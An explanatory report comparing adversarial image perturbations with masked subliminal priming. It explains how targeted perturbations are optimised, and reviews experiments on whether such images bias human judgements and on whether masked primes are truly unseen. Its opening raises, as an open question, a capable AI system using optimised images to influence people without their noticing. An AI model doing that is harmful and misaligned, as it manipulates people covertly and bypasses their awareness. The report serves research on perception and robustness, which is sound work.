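# Adversarial images and subliminal priming compared

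## What are adversarial images and subliminal primes?

Adversarial images are pictures that an optimisation procedure has altered so that a neural network misclassifies them. The alteration is usually small, so an altered photograph of a bear still looks like a bear to people even though the network labels it a truck. In experimental psychology, subliminal primes are words, shapes or pictures that an experimenter shows so briefly, or covers so quickly, that the viewer is unaware of them by some test. They may still change how the viewer responds to what comes next. Computer scientists first described adversarial images around 2013, more than a century after psychologists began arguing about perception without awareness.

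An experiment in 2018 connected the two subjects when a group led from Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, flashed adversarial images at people and recorded what they reported seeing. It raised the still open question of how far a capable AI system could use optimised images to influence people without their noticing. Subliminal stimuli are the nearest precedent, and their history of laboratory effects, advertising folklore and failed replications may show how seriously to take this concern.

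### How an optimiser alters a picture

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in the colour values of a picture and outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list, say 0.93 for "cat" and 0.02 for "dog". Each pixel has red, green and blue values between 0 and 255. Raising the red value of one pixel by a single unit shifts all the probabilities very slightly. Because the network is a chain of differentiable functions, a program can calculate the direction and steepness of that shift for every pixel value at once, giving a list of slopes called the gradient.

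To turn a cat into a "dog", the attacker names "dog" as the target class and defines a cost that falls as the network's probability for "dog" rises. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, used the standard choice:

J(X) = −log P(target class | X)

Here X is the picture, and J reaches zero when the network is certain of the target. The program then changes every pixel value by the same rule, many times over:

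new value = clip(old value − α × sign(slope of J), original − ε, original + ε)

The sign function keeps the direction of the slope and discards its steepness, so each value moves up or down by a fixed step α, which was 2 in the 2018 study. The clip function keeps every value within ε of its starting value. The difference between the final picture and the original is the adversarial perturbation. This kind of attack is targeted, whereas an untargeted attack only lowers the probability of the correct class, without specifying which wrong class should replace it.

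The limit ε (epsilon) is the most that any pixel value may change. Suppose a brown pixel has red at 120, green at 90 and blue at 60. With ε = 2, red must stay between 118 and 122, green between 88 and 92, and blue between 58 and 62, so the pixel remains practically the same brown. With ε = 32, red can be anywhere from 88 to 152, green from 58 to 122 and blue from 28 to 92, so the pixel can range from dark chocolate to light tan. A value that changes in steps of 2 reaches the smaller limit in one step and the larger limit in sixteen steps in the same direction. The two limits are less than 1% and about an eighth of the full scale.

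A change of two units per value can matter to a network because the effects of many such changes add up. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, and the program shifts each in whichever direction helps the target class.

Both limits appear in experiments on people. Elsayed and colleagues chose ε = 32, expecting viewers to notice the perturbation but judging it too small to change what the picture showed to someone with time to look. They first compressed the pixel values into the range from 40 to 215 so that the perturbation would not push any of them off the scale. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) used lower limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16 in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They describe such a picture as carrying a predominant signal from the original photograph and a subordinate one from the perturbation. Ordinary viewers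 classify the picture by the photograph, while the networks under attack classify it by the perturbation.

Elsayed and colleagues define an adversarial image as one designed to cause a mistake, meaning an answer that differs from the label people give the unaltered picture. They reject definitions that require the alteration to be invisible, or people and machines to disagree about the image, because either requirement would rule out adversarial images for humans by definition.

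### Transfer, and why a brain needs it

The procedure above requires the network's parameters, the millions of numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. Nobody has the equivalent numbers for a human brain, so nobody can compute how changing the red in a given pixel would change a viewer's chance of answering "dog". Measuring the slopes by trial and error would also be impractical, because testing one pixel value per presentation would take nearly 200,000 presentations for a single step, and human answers are noisy.

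Transfer is the effect of a perturbation on a system other than the one it was optimised against. Perturbations often transfer between networks with different architectures or training data, and sometimes between quite different learning methods. An attacker can therefore optimise a perturbation against a network he owns and try it on one he cannot inspect, which is called a black-box attack. Transfer also makes it possible to try the perturbation on a person instead of a second network.

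Attackers improve transfer by optimising against several networks at once, called an ensemble. The 2018 study used ten and combined their probabilities by the geometric mean. If one network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.001, the ordinary average is 0.45, but the geometric mean is only 0.03. The program cannot get a high geometric mean by fooling only some of the networks, so it tends towards changes that work on all of them. For the main set, the researchers then kept only the pictures that fooled all ten.

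Two further adjustments brought the problem closer to human viewing. Elsayed and colleagues put a layer in front of the networks that blurs the picture in imitation of the eye. The eye resolves fine detail only near the centre of gaze, so a person would miss a perturbation that depended on fine detail at the edge of the picture. Veerabadran and colleagues ran most of their experiments online, where they could not control screens or seating, so they rotated, resized and shifted the picture at random at each step of the optimisation. This favoured perturbations that survive such changes.

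### Priming and masking

In a priming experiment, a person sees a prime and then a target, and responds to the target. *The Flexibility of Nonconsciously Deployed Cognitive Processes* describes a widely used task in which both are digits. The target is any digit from 1 to 9 except 5, and the person presses one key if it is larger than 5 and another if it is smaller. A trial is congruent if the prime and target are on the same side of 5, as with 7 and then 9, and incongruent if they are on opposite sides, as with 2 and then 9. The priming effect is the difference in response time or errors between congruent and incongruent trials.

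The usual explanation is that the prime triggers its own response, which helps or hinders the response to the target. Other designs, such as semantic priming, work differently. "Butter" may speed the reading of "bread" because their meanings are related, even though both words require the same key press.

The term "priming" is also used for social priming, the claim that incidental cues, usually visible ones, change later social behaviour. Social priming involves different kinds of cues, delays and outcomes from the laboratory procedure, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

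Masked priming adds a step that hides the prime. In backward masking, the experimenter shows a pattern right after a brief image, which makes the image harder or impossible to see. The effect depends heavily on the gap between the two. *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness* (Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene, 2007) puts the threshold at about 50 milliseconds (ms), below which people fail to perceive the image. The mask may be visual noise or a jumble of shapes, and some experimenters put one before the prime as well as after it. The target can also serve as the mask. In the arrow task in *The Validity of d′ Measures* (Vermeiren and Cleeremans, 2012), a small arrow appears for 13 ms, followed by a blank screen for 13 to 80 ms. A larger arrow then appears for 140 ms, with a white shape cut into it that covers the place where the small one had been.

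### What "subliminal" means, and how to test it

A stimulus is subliminal if it is below the threshold of awareness. There is more than one such threshold, so a claim that a stimulus was subliminal means little unless researchers say how they tested for awareness.

The simplest test is to ask people whether they saw anything, or to have them rate their experience on a scale. In *Studying unconscious processing* (Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues, 2025), most of the 32 contributing researchers preferred a four-point scale: no experience, a brief glimpse, an almost clear image and a clear image. The subjective threshold is the point below which people say that they see nothing. Its weakness is that people differ in how much they need to see before they report seeing something, so if two viewers have the same faint impression, the more cautious one may report nothing.

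The alternative is to test performance. In a forced-choice test, the person must choose between given answers, such as whether a hidden arrow pointed left or right, even if they are guessing. The objective threshold is the point below which people both say they see nothing and guess at chance. It is usually the stricter standard, because someone who denies seeing an arrow may still guess its direction better than chance. *The Relation Between Subjective and Objective Measures of Visual Awareness* (Kiefer and Kammer, 2024) describes another way to set both thresholds, using the inflection points of curves that show how accuracy and reported clarity rise with the time before the mask. A stimulus just below such a threshold may still be visible on some trials.

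Raw accuracy is a poor guide to chance performance, because people have habits. Someone who answers "left" nearly every time will be right about nearly every left-pointing arrow. The measure d′ (d-prime) corrects for this. It treats "left" as the signal and compares the hit rate H, the share of left-pointing arrows that the person calls left, with the false-alarm rate F, the share of right-pointing arrows that the person also calls left:

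d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 0.50 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes roughly 1. A person who says "left" to 84% of left-pointing arrows and 50% of right-pointing ones has a d′ of about 1. Someone who says "left" to 84% of both has a d′ of 0, because the answers carry no information about the arrow's direction. Researchers usually run this test after the priming task, using the same sequence of displays but asking participants to judge the prime and ignore the target. A priming effect together with a d′ near 0 is the classic evidence for processing without awareness, though specialists dispute how well any of these tests measures awareness.

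A person may also see a stimulus clearly but not recognise that it is affecting a judgement, which is called unattributed influence in this report. Stockart and colleagues class such cases as "implicit" and exclude them from their definition of unconscious processing. The distinction matters for adversarial images because a viewer can often see that a picture looks grainy or odd and take the oddness for noise.

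### The two trials side by side

The typical timings for masked priming come from *Degree and Complexity of Non-conscious Emotional Information Processing* (Rohr and Wentura, 2021), a review of studies in which people sort words or faces as positive or negative. The adversarial trial comes from the 2018 experiment.

| Step | Masked priming, with typical timings from Rohr and Wentura | Masked adversarial image, as in Elsayed and colleagues |
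|---|---|---|
| Fixation | A cross marks where to look (700 ms in the arrow task of Vermeiren and Cleeremans) | A cross marks where to look, for 500 to 1,000 ms |
| Brief stimulus | The prime, for 20 to 50 ms | The adversarial image, for 63 ms (71 ms in some sessions) |
| Mask | A pattern straight after the prime; the target usually starts less than 100 ms after the prime did | Ten high-contrast random patterns, 20 ms each |
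| Target | A second, clearly visible stimulus, for 500 ms or longer | None |
| Response | A fast choice about the target | A forced choice between two classes, such as cat or dog, about the image itself |

In an adversarial trial, the perturbation appears during the same 63 ms and on the same pixels as the photograph participants are asked about, so there is no separate prime. In a priming experiment, the experimenter can swap a congruent prime for an incongruent one without changing the target. The nearest equivalent with an adversarial image is to keep the photograph and change the perturbation added to it.

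The masks also serve different purposes. In a priming trial, the mask is meant to keep the prime out of awareness. In the adversarial trial, the person knows that a picture has appeared and tries to name it, and the masks limit how long the brain can process it. Elsayed and colleagues wanted people to make some errors even on unaltered pictures, so that a small effect of the perturbation would show up in the error rate.

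## What happened when people were shown adversarial images?

Adversarial images moved people's answers slightly towards the class the attacker had chosen. The main evidence comes from two papers by overlapping teams at Google. In 2018 the researchers flashed pictures at 38 people in a laboratory. In 2023 they reported four online experiments, each with about 400 people, who could look at the pictures for as long as they liked. Psychologists outside Google have debated a related claim, that people can work out which label a network will give to an image that looks meaningless.

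### The 2018 experiment

Elsayed and colleagues tested 38 people with normal or corrected vision, recruited from their own institute. Each person sat 61 cm from a screen in a dim room and saw pictures about 15 cm square. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 ms, followed by masks, and the person then had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons. Everyone began with practice trials, in which the pictures stayed up longer and the researchers told them whether they were right. Each person then completed between 140 and 950 trials.

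Each session used one pair of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. The photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures used to train image classifiers. The researchers removed photographs that people could have sorted by colour or brightness alone. For example, they dropped pictures with large green lawns because nearly all of them showed dogs.

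The researchers used both the short exposure and the blurring layer on the ten networks to make human and network vision more alike. Signals in these networks travel only forwards, from the pixels to the answer, whereas the visual cortex also has many connections running back from later stages to earlier ones. A viewer has little time to use those connections when a mask appears after only 63 ms.

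### Why there were four conditions

The "image" condition used photographs without a perturbation. It measured how often people made mistakes simply because the picture vanished so quickly.

In the "adv" condition, the researchers added a perturbation with ε = 32 that pushed the networks towards the other class in the pair, so that they labelled a cat as a dog, for example. A rise in people's errors in this condition would show that the perturbation affected their answers, but almost any noise added to an image might have the same effect.

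The "flip" condition partly addressed that problem. The researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph, which kept the size and texture of the changes but broke their alignment with the picture. Flipping almost eliminated the effect on networks. Two networks not used in the optimisation gave the attacker's class for between 57% and 89% of the adversarial pictures, depending on the network and the pair of classes, but for no more than 1.5% of the flipped ones.

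In the "false" condition, neither available answer was correct. A person in a cat-and-dog session might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "cat" or "dog" and have to choose one of the two. The researchers raised ε to 40 for these pictures and accepted any that fooled at least seven of the ten networks.

This condition rules out the explanation that perturbations only damage pictures. When people must label a picture of a cat as "cat" or "dog", every mistake is a "dog" answer, so damage alone could look like a successful attack. If the picture shows an aeroplane instead, damage alone gives them no reason to prefer either answer, and they would match the attacker's target half the time. A higher rate means that the perturbation carries some information about its target, but not that anyone saw a dog. A person who noticed a few thin lines on an aeroplane's wing might choose "spider" over "snake"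 without mistaking the aeroplane for either.

### Results for each pair of classes

| Pair | People | Success against the two test networks | False condition: choice of the attacker's class | Lower accuracy for adv than for flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 35 | 87% and 89% | Above chance | p < 0.001 |
| Spider and snake | 24 | 85% and 87% | Above chance, the largest effect | p = 0.05 |
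| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 57% and 74% | Above chance, the smallest effect | p < 0.001 |

In the false condition, people chose the attacker's class more than half the time for all three pairs. They also answered fastest for spiders and snakes and slowest for vegetables. Elsayed and colleagues took this as a sign that people felt more confident where the perturbation worked better.

When the correct answer was available, people were less accurate on adversarial pictures than on unaltered or flipped ones. The evidence for the difference between adversarial and flipped pictures was weakest for spiders and snakes, the pair that gave the largest effect in the false condition. This may be partly because that pair had the fewest participants. People tended to take longer over adversarial pictures, perhaps because the photograph and the perturbation favoured different answers, but only two of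 the response-time comparisons were statistically significant.

Elsayed and colleagues published the accuracy rates as a bar chart without printing the numbers, and later authors have summarised them slightly differently. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, say that accuracy fell by less than 10% from unaltered to adversarial pictures. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) gives a fall of about 10%.

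Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Human*, a set of slides for a talk, that transfer to people "mostly vanishes" with long viewing. One of their examples is a photograph of a spider with a perturbation towards "snake". Four of the six people who saw it briefly called it a snake, compared with one of the four who saw the unaltered photograph. In a survey after the experiment, 13 people looked at the adversarial version for longer and none called it a snake. A single picture and 13 viewers are weak evidence for the conclusion.

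The first version of *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) opened with a counterexample, a cat that looks like a dog even to someone who studies the picture, although the cat's whiskers and the original outline of its head remain visible. The researchers asked whether such a picture is still a cat that fools people or has become a picture of a dog. In the published version, they limited their claim to viewers short of time, because people without a time limit generally still named the original class.

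### The 2023 paper reused the 2018 data

Experiment 1 in Veerabadran and colleagues' paper is the 2018 experiment reported again, not a replication. They write in their data availability statement that it "was originally presented in Elsayed et al., 2018". The participant numbers are the same in both papers (38 participants, with 35 for cats and dogs, 24 for spiders and snakes, and 32 for vegetables), as are the screen, exposure times and trial counts. The two papers therefore contain only one laboratory data set between them, and it should be counted once.

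The later paper, unlike the earlier one, reports how much higher the error rate was for adversarial pictures than for flipped ones. Averaged over the three pairs, the difference was 4 to 9 percentage points (the 95% confidence interval, or range of values reasonably compatible with the data). The true range may be somewhat wider because the statistical test appears to treat the 91 combinations of person and pair (35 + 24 + 32) as separate observations, although the same 38 people supplied all of them.

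Veerabadran and colleagues also list weaknesses in the experiment. An ε of 32 is larger than attackers normally use against networks. A forced choice between cat and dog cannot show whether the perturbation made a cat look more like a dog or just less like a cat. They do not mention the false condition here, although it partly answers this question. Finally, they say the perturbation may have hidden part of the object.

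### Could the perturbation simply hide the object?

Elsayed and colleagues noticed that the perturbations often broke up the edges of objects. Suppose a perturbation breaks up the outline of a cat's ears. When the researchers turn it upside down, the same changes may land on the carpet, where they don't make the cat harder to recognize. People would then make more errors on the adversarial picture than on the one with the flipped perturbation, even if nothing in the perturbation looked like a dog.

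If the adversarial changes hid details in a picture, extra time would be of limited help because viewers could not recover those details. Veerabadran and colleagues therefore repeated the cat-and-dog task online with 50 new participants and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% for adversarial pictures and 8.9% for flipped ones. The researchers accepted that hidden details may account for some of the effect in the laboratory.

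It is hard to say how much the effect changes with long viewing. The 4.6-point difference falls within the laboratory range of 4 to 9 points, but the new participants used their own screens and judged only one pair of classes, so subtracting one result from the other would not reliably measure the change. The errors could also have persisted because the perturbation added dog-like features that people could see when given enough time. Either way, the errors are evidence against the claim that the effect mostly disappears with long viewing.

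However, hiding part of the object cannot explain the results in the false condition, because covering part of an aeroplane does not make "dog" a better answer than "cat". Accuracy probably fell both because the picture was damaged and because people were pushed towards the attacker's class. The false condition is better evidence of that push than the fall in accuracy is.

### Pairs of pictures with no time limit

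The online experiments dropped the masks and the time pressure, and used smaller perturbations. People saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, with a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?", and both pictures stayed on the screen until they answered. Because both versions came from the same photograph, any consistent preference had to come from the perturbations.

For Experiments 2 to 4, the researchers optimised the images against six networks and set ε at 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each person completed 104 trials. Eight were catch trials with an obvious answer, such as an unaltered dog beside an unaltered cat. The program ended the session of anyone who failed one catch trial, or two in Experiment 4.

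In Experiment 2, 389 people compared two versions of the same image, such as a picture of a cat. One perturbation raised the networks' confidence in "cat" and the other lowered it. People chose the version that raised confidence on about 53% to 55% of trials, averaged over the four values of ε. One perturbation may have sharpened the cat and the other blurred it, which could explain the result.

Experiment 3 used photographs of things unrelated to the perturbation's target. The 396 participants might see an omelette with a perturbation towards "cat" beside the same omelette with that perturbation mirrored from left to right. Mirroring is a stricter control than turning the perturbation upside down, because the left and right halves of a photograph tend to resemble each other more than the top and bottom do. People chose the adversarial version on 55% to 57% of trials. That version was also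 more visibly distorted, but Veerabadran and colleagues ran a further control and found that perceived distortion did not explain the choices.

Experiment 4 gives the most convincing result. Its 389 participants saw, for example, one omelette perturbed towards "cat" and another perturbed towards "truck". In some blocks of trials they chose the more cat-like picture, and in others the more truck-like one. Someone who always preferred the sharper picture, or the dirtier one, would give the same answer to both questions and match the networks' classifications only half the time. Participants' choices again matched them on 55% to 57% of trials. The experiment uses the same logic as the 2018 false condition, but with smaller perturbations and no time pressure. However, asking which omelette looks more like a cat is an odd question, and people may interpret it in different ways.

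The bias grew with ε but was already detectable at ε = 2. In Experiment 4, people chose in the predicted direction on 52% of trials at that limit, compared with 85.3% for a network that was not used in the optimisation.

If the 96 real trials were split equally among the four limits, each person judged 24 pairs at ε = 2. An agreement rate of 52% means each person agreed with the networks on about 12.5 of those pairs, compared with the 12 expected by chance. Nobody could detect that difference in one person, but over 389 people it adds up to about 190 extra choices out of 9,300, which is more than chance would plausibly produce.

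Participants do not seem to have felt the influence. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that people typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. This is one reason the 2023 paper compares the effect with priming.

Several checks make a statistical accident unlikely. All twelve conditions, four in each experiment, showed a bias above chance, and a handful of unusual pictures did not account for the result in Experiment 4. The pictures that biased people's choices most also tended to be those that most affected an independent network, although the correlations were weak (0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in the three experiments). The researchers found no sign that more conspicuous perturbations had a greater effect. The perturbation could bias a choice between two nearly identical pictures of an omelette, but people made few errors when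 asked to name a single adversarial picture, even at ε = 16.

Some of the gap between people and networks is due to inattention, since people who stop looking answer at random and pull the average towards 50%. Veerabadran and colleagues think deeper differences matter more. People learn from a visual world richer than a set of photographs, use vision for many purposes besides naming things, perceive scenes as solid objects in space, and have feedback connections in the visual cortex. They point out that researchers have made networks harder to fool by giving them some version of each.

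### Which networks affect people most

Experiment 5 compared perturbations from two kinds of network. Convolutional networks pass small filters over a picture, each covering one small area at a time, and their design draws on the biology of the visual system. Self-attention networks cut the picture into patches and relate every patch to every other. The researchers trained both kinds on the same images, and they were about equally accurate on ordinary photographs (86.3% and 86.6%).

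The 396 participants saw two versions of a photograph, one perturbed using convolutional networks and the other using self-attention networks. Both were perturbed towards the same class with ε = 16, and participants chose the one that looked more like that class. They picked the self-attention version on about 60% to 63% of trials. This preference is larger than in any of Experiments 2 to 4, but those experiments did not measure which of two attacks people find more convincing. When the researchers tested the two kinds of perturbation separately, in a version of Experiment 4, people chose the predicted picture on 51.5% of trials with convolutional networks and 52.5% with self-attention networks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

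People probably had this preference because the self-attention networks produced perturbations with more edges, often following contours in the original photograph. They tended to prefer the picture whose perturbation had stronger edges, although the correlation was only 0.16. So at least part of the effect seems to come from faint edges that a person could in principle see. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* also supports this, reporting that recognisable features arise in perturbations even when nobody has optimised for them. An attacker who wanted more of these features could try using robust networks, which are trained to resist attacks.

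The blurring layer, which imitates the eye, mattered less than the 2018 researchers had assumed. Veerabadran and colleagues kept it for Experiments 2 to 4 but could not detect a reliably strong increase in human bias from it.

### Can people guess what a network will see?

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) mainly used "fooling" images, which are abstract patterns that nobody would mistake for ordinary photographs but that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. For example, a network might label a golden blob a "bagel". They told people that a machine had named each picture and asked them to guess its answer. Across eight experiments with 1,800 people, most participants agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to what networks will do.

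Dujmović and colleagues objected that Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of people who scored above chance, even if only slightly. In the experiments with 48 possible labels, chance is one match in 48 pictures, so a person with two matches counted as agreeing with the network. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that, by this method, 45% of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing. They reanalyzed the data to find how often the average person matched the network.

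| Task in Zhou and Firestone | People above chance, as first reported | Average agreement, from Dujmović and colleagues | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns: the network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns: the network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns: guess the network's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns: "What is this?", with 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
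| Coloured static: match one of eight images to a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch in one corner | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with an adversarial surface texture | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

Both columns of results are correct, but they measure different things. People clearly did better than chance, but with 48 labels to choose from, they disagreed with the network on about nine pictures in ten. None of the 335 people in those two experiments matched it on half the pictures. A separate reanalysis on a blog, *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* (2019), counted only the people in the first experiment who were above chance by a statistically reliable margin and got 81.2% instead of 98%.

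Dujmović and colleagues then tested whether agreement depended on which labels people could choose from. They showed 200 people ten of the same patterns, with four labels for each. Half the participants saw the network's label beside three random ones, and the rest saw it beside three that the researchers had picked because the objects they named shared some visible feature with the pattern. For example, one pattern contains a glowing orange curve, which the network labels a volcano, and the competing labels were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement with the network was 49.8% with random labels and 28.5% with competing ones, compared with 25% expected by chance. The network had assigned more than 99% confidence to its label with all 1,000 of its classes available.

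Zhou and Firestone anticipated this problem. In their second experiment, they used the network's second choice as the wrong answer, such as "pretzel" against "bagel", and average agreement fell from 74% to 62%. But Dujmović and colleagues point out that when a network assigns 99% confidence to its first choice, its second choice may be a weak alternative. Labels picked by people were a harder test of human vision.

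The results also depended on which images were used. For the same ten classes, Dujmović and colleagues found other fooling images on which people scored below chance, even when the wrong answers were random labels. They also generated their own images of static with a gradient method, and people could not reliably match any of them to its label. They then picked 20 images on which at least nine of ten networks agreed. If images that transfer well between networks also transfer well to people, people should have agreed strongly with the networks on these. People scored above chance with random labels but slightly below chance with competing ones.

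That last result weakens an assumption behind the 2018 experiment, that strong transfer between networks makes transfer to people more likely. *SCOOTER* (2025), which studied how easily people notice that an image has been altered, likewise found almost no relation between noticing and the number of networks the image fooled. This is only indirect evidence, because noticing an alteration is different from being misled by it.

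Dujmović and colleagues have the better case on the degree of agreement. But their competing labels do not show that people got nothing from the images, because the researchers chose those labels to fit. A viewer may still infer from an orange curve that "volcano" is more likely than "penguin", even if the curve does not help them choose between "volcano" and "lamp". Zhou and Firestone accept a similar view. They doubt that people spontaneously recognised most of the images, which they compare to a cloud that looks like a dog without appearing to be one.

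Zhou and Firestone also doubted that people could see anything in subtler attacks, such as the famous panda photograph that a network labels a gibbon. The online experiments at ε = 2 came close to testing this, and showed a small bias where they might have expected none. The panda's perturbation was even smaller, too small for an ordinary image file to store.

The dispute over labels applies to the Google experiments too. All four pairs in Experiment 4 combined an animal with an object: sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, elephant and clock. A perturbation that vaguely suggested fur or limbs could have produced the result without looking like any particular animal. The 2018 false condition used more similar pairs, such as cat and dog, and still produced a bias, but with ε = 40 and images shown for 63 ms. Neither paper tests whether a perturbation with ε = 2 can make people choose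 "cat" over "dog".

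## What can a masked prime do, and was it really unseen?

A masked prime can speed up or slow down a simple response to the next stimulus by a few hundredths of a second, if that stimulus follows almost at once. Psychologists have produced this effect with words, numbers, colours and arrows. They still disagree about how much of a prime's meaning viewers process, and about whether participants were really unaware of the primes. The second dispute is largely about statistics, because a person's awareness of an image lasting 40 milliseconds (ms) is about as hard to measure as the image's effect.

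### Words that prime for a tenth of a second

The psychologist Anthony Marcel published the best-known early experiments on masked words in 1983. Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2014) describe a typical trial in *On the other side of the mirror*. A participant might see "salt" for an instant, then a mask, then the target "pepper". People could not recall or identify "salt", but they still processed "pepper" more easily than an unrelated word such as "lotus". The usual explanation was that the mind stores words in a network, where activating one word partly activates its neighbours. "Nurse" would activate "doctor" strongly and "uniform" weakly. If this happens automatically whenever the brain registers a word, it may happen even when the person doesn't notice the word.

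Other laboratories struggled to get such results. Greenwald, Draine and Abrams (1996), in *Three Cognitive Markers of Unconscious Semantic Activation*, wrote that published replications were rare and that many researchers had unpublished failures to repeat their own or other people's findings. To address this, they had participants sort words as pleasant or unpleasant, or first names as male or female, by pressing a key within a short window that at first ran from 383 to 517 ms after the target appeared. People trying hard to be quick at such a task usually take 550 to 650 ms, so participants made many mistakes, and the prime's influence showed up in those mistakes.

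The primes lasted 17, 33 or 50 ms and appeared between two strings of consonants. Greenwald and colleagues expressed the priming effect as a d′ by scoring each answer against the prime instead of the target. If people answer "male" on 60% of trials when the prime is a male name and on 50% when it is a female name, the priming d′ is z(0.60) − z(0.50), or about 0.25.

The researchers varied the gap between the start of the prime and the start of the target from 67 to 400 ms. Priming stayed strong across the whole range in sessions without masks, where people could easily read the prime. With masked primes, it was strong at 67 ms but weak once the gap exceeded 100 ms. Nearly all earlier studies had used gaps of more than 250 ms, which would explain why masked priming had been so hard to find.

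A visible prime also had less influence just after a trial on which the prime and target had conflicted, as if people had learned to rely on it less. A masked prime had the same influence whatever had happened on the previous trial. Greenwald and colleagues suggested that the mask stops the word from passing from a brief sensory store into working memory. If so, the word's meaning is active only for a moment, and a masked word is unlikely to influence a purchase hours later.

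### Numbers that reach the motor cortex

In 1998 the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues used numbers to test how far the brain processes a masked prime. Their participants judged whether a target was larger or smaller than 5. The timings come from a set of lecture slides, *L'inconscient cognitif et la profondeur des opérations subliminales* (Dehaene, 2009). The prime was 1, 4, 6 or 9, written as a digit or a word, and it lasted 43 ms. A mask of random letters came before it and another after it, each for 71 ms. The target then appeared for 200 ms, beginning 114 ms after the prime did.

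Twelve people completed 512 trials each. They responded about 24 ms faster when the prime and target were both above 5 or both below it. The speedup did not depend on notation, so the word "FOUR" could prime the digit 1.

The researchers also recorded activity in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Each side of the motor cortex controls the opposite hand, so a difference in activity between the two sides shows which hand a person is preparing to use. On incongruent trials, electrical recordings showed that people first prepared to press the key that matched the prime, then the key that matched the target. Brain scans showed a similar pattern. Halfway through the experiment, the researchers switched which hand meant "larger", and the hand that the primes activated switched too. Dehaene concluded that people can unconsciously process a masked number through every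 stage of the task, from recognizing it to preparing a key press.

He explains priming by proposing that the brain collects evidence for each response until one response reaches a threshold. A masked prime adds evidence first, so a congruent target needs to add less, while an incongruent target has to outweigh evidence for the other response. Experiments with arrows by Dirk Vorberg and colleagues fit this account. The priming effect grew steadily as the gap between prime and target increased, because the prime had longer to contribute, while people's ability to identify the masked arrow's direction stayed at chance. The arrow experiments used only short gaps, so this growth need not conflict with the fading effect of masked words.

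Thomas Schmidt asked people to move a finger from the centre of the display to a target of a particular colour. Coloured primes shown for 10 ms just before the targets affected the path of the finger as it moved.

### Do people understand the prime?

The number results have a less interesting explanation. Someone who has pressed the left key dozens of times for a visible 4 may have linked the shape of the 4 directly to that key. A masked 4 could then start the same key press before the brain has compared 4 with 5.

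The psychologist Markus Damian made this argument in 2001, after finding that masked words affected responses only if the same words also served as visible targets. In *Parts Outweigh the Whole (Word) in Unconscious Analysis of Meaning*, Abrams and Greenwald reported that the masked non-word "anrm" acted as a pleasant prime after people had repeatedly sorted the visible words "angel" and "warm" as pleasant. Because "anrm" means nothing, its effect must have come from fragments of the words people had practised on.

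Dehaene answers with several findings that practised links cannot easily explain. The number priming was already present in the first 32 trials after people got a new instruction about which hand to use, and it did not grow with training. It also extended to numbers that people never saw as targets. In 2001 Lionel Naccache and Dehaene kept 1, 4, 6 and 9 as the targets but added 2, 3, 7 and 8 as primes. The practised primes produced a 22 ms effect and the new ones a 10 ms effect, both statistically significant.

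A further comparison kept the required key press the same. Before the target 9, the primes "NINE" and "SIX" both call for the "larger" key, so a link between shapes and keys should make them equally helpful. But people responded faster after "NINE", even when the prime was a word and the target a digit, which suggests that the brain had registered the quantity as well as the shape. A region of the parietal cortex that is active in many kinds of number tasks also responded differently to repeated and changed quantities.

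Wilfried Kunde, Andrea Kiesel and Joachim Hoffmann proposed in 2003 a third possibility, that people prepare for the stimuli they expect before the trials begin, and that a masked prime has an effect if it matches something they have prepared for. A person who expects numbers between 1 and 9 could be ready for a 3 without having practised on it. This could explain the 10 ms effect of the new primes without assuming that anyone compared a masked 3 with 5. It explains the results for "NINE" and "SIX" less easily, because both words should match the same prepared response.

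Numbers may also be an unusually easy case, because there are few of them and everyone knows them well. Sid Kouider and Emmanuel Dupoux tested ordinary words, showing people a written prime before a spoken target and asking whether the target was a real word. At a gap of 67 ms, the prime sped up responses by 97 ms among the 12 participants who were aware of the primes. Among the 12 who were not, the effect was 14 ms and not statistically significant. When Kouider and Dehaene later tried the same thing with numbers, they found priming from written to spoken forms, although people identified the masked number only 51.9% of the time when choosing between two answers. The evidence that masked primes convey meaning is therefore better for small sets of numbers than for language in general.

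### What would count as not seeing the prime?

Three years after Marcel's experiments, Daniel Holender reviewed the main methods used to show that people understand unseen words. According to Doyen and colleagues, he set out the proof needed to establish that a person was unaware of a word, and found that none of the earlier results met that standard. A participant who cannot report "salt" after an experiment may have seen it faintly and forgotten it. Holender wanted direct evidence that people could not have consciously perceived the prime when it appeared.

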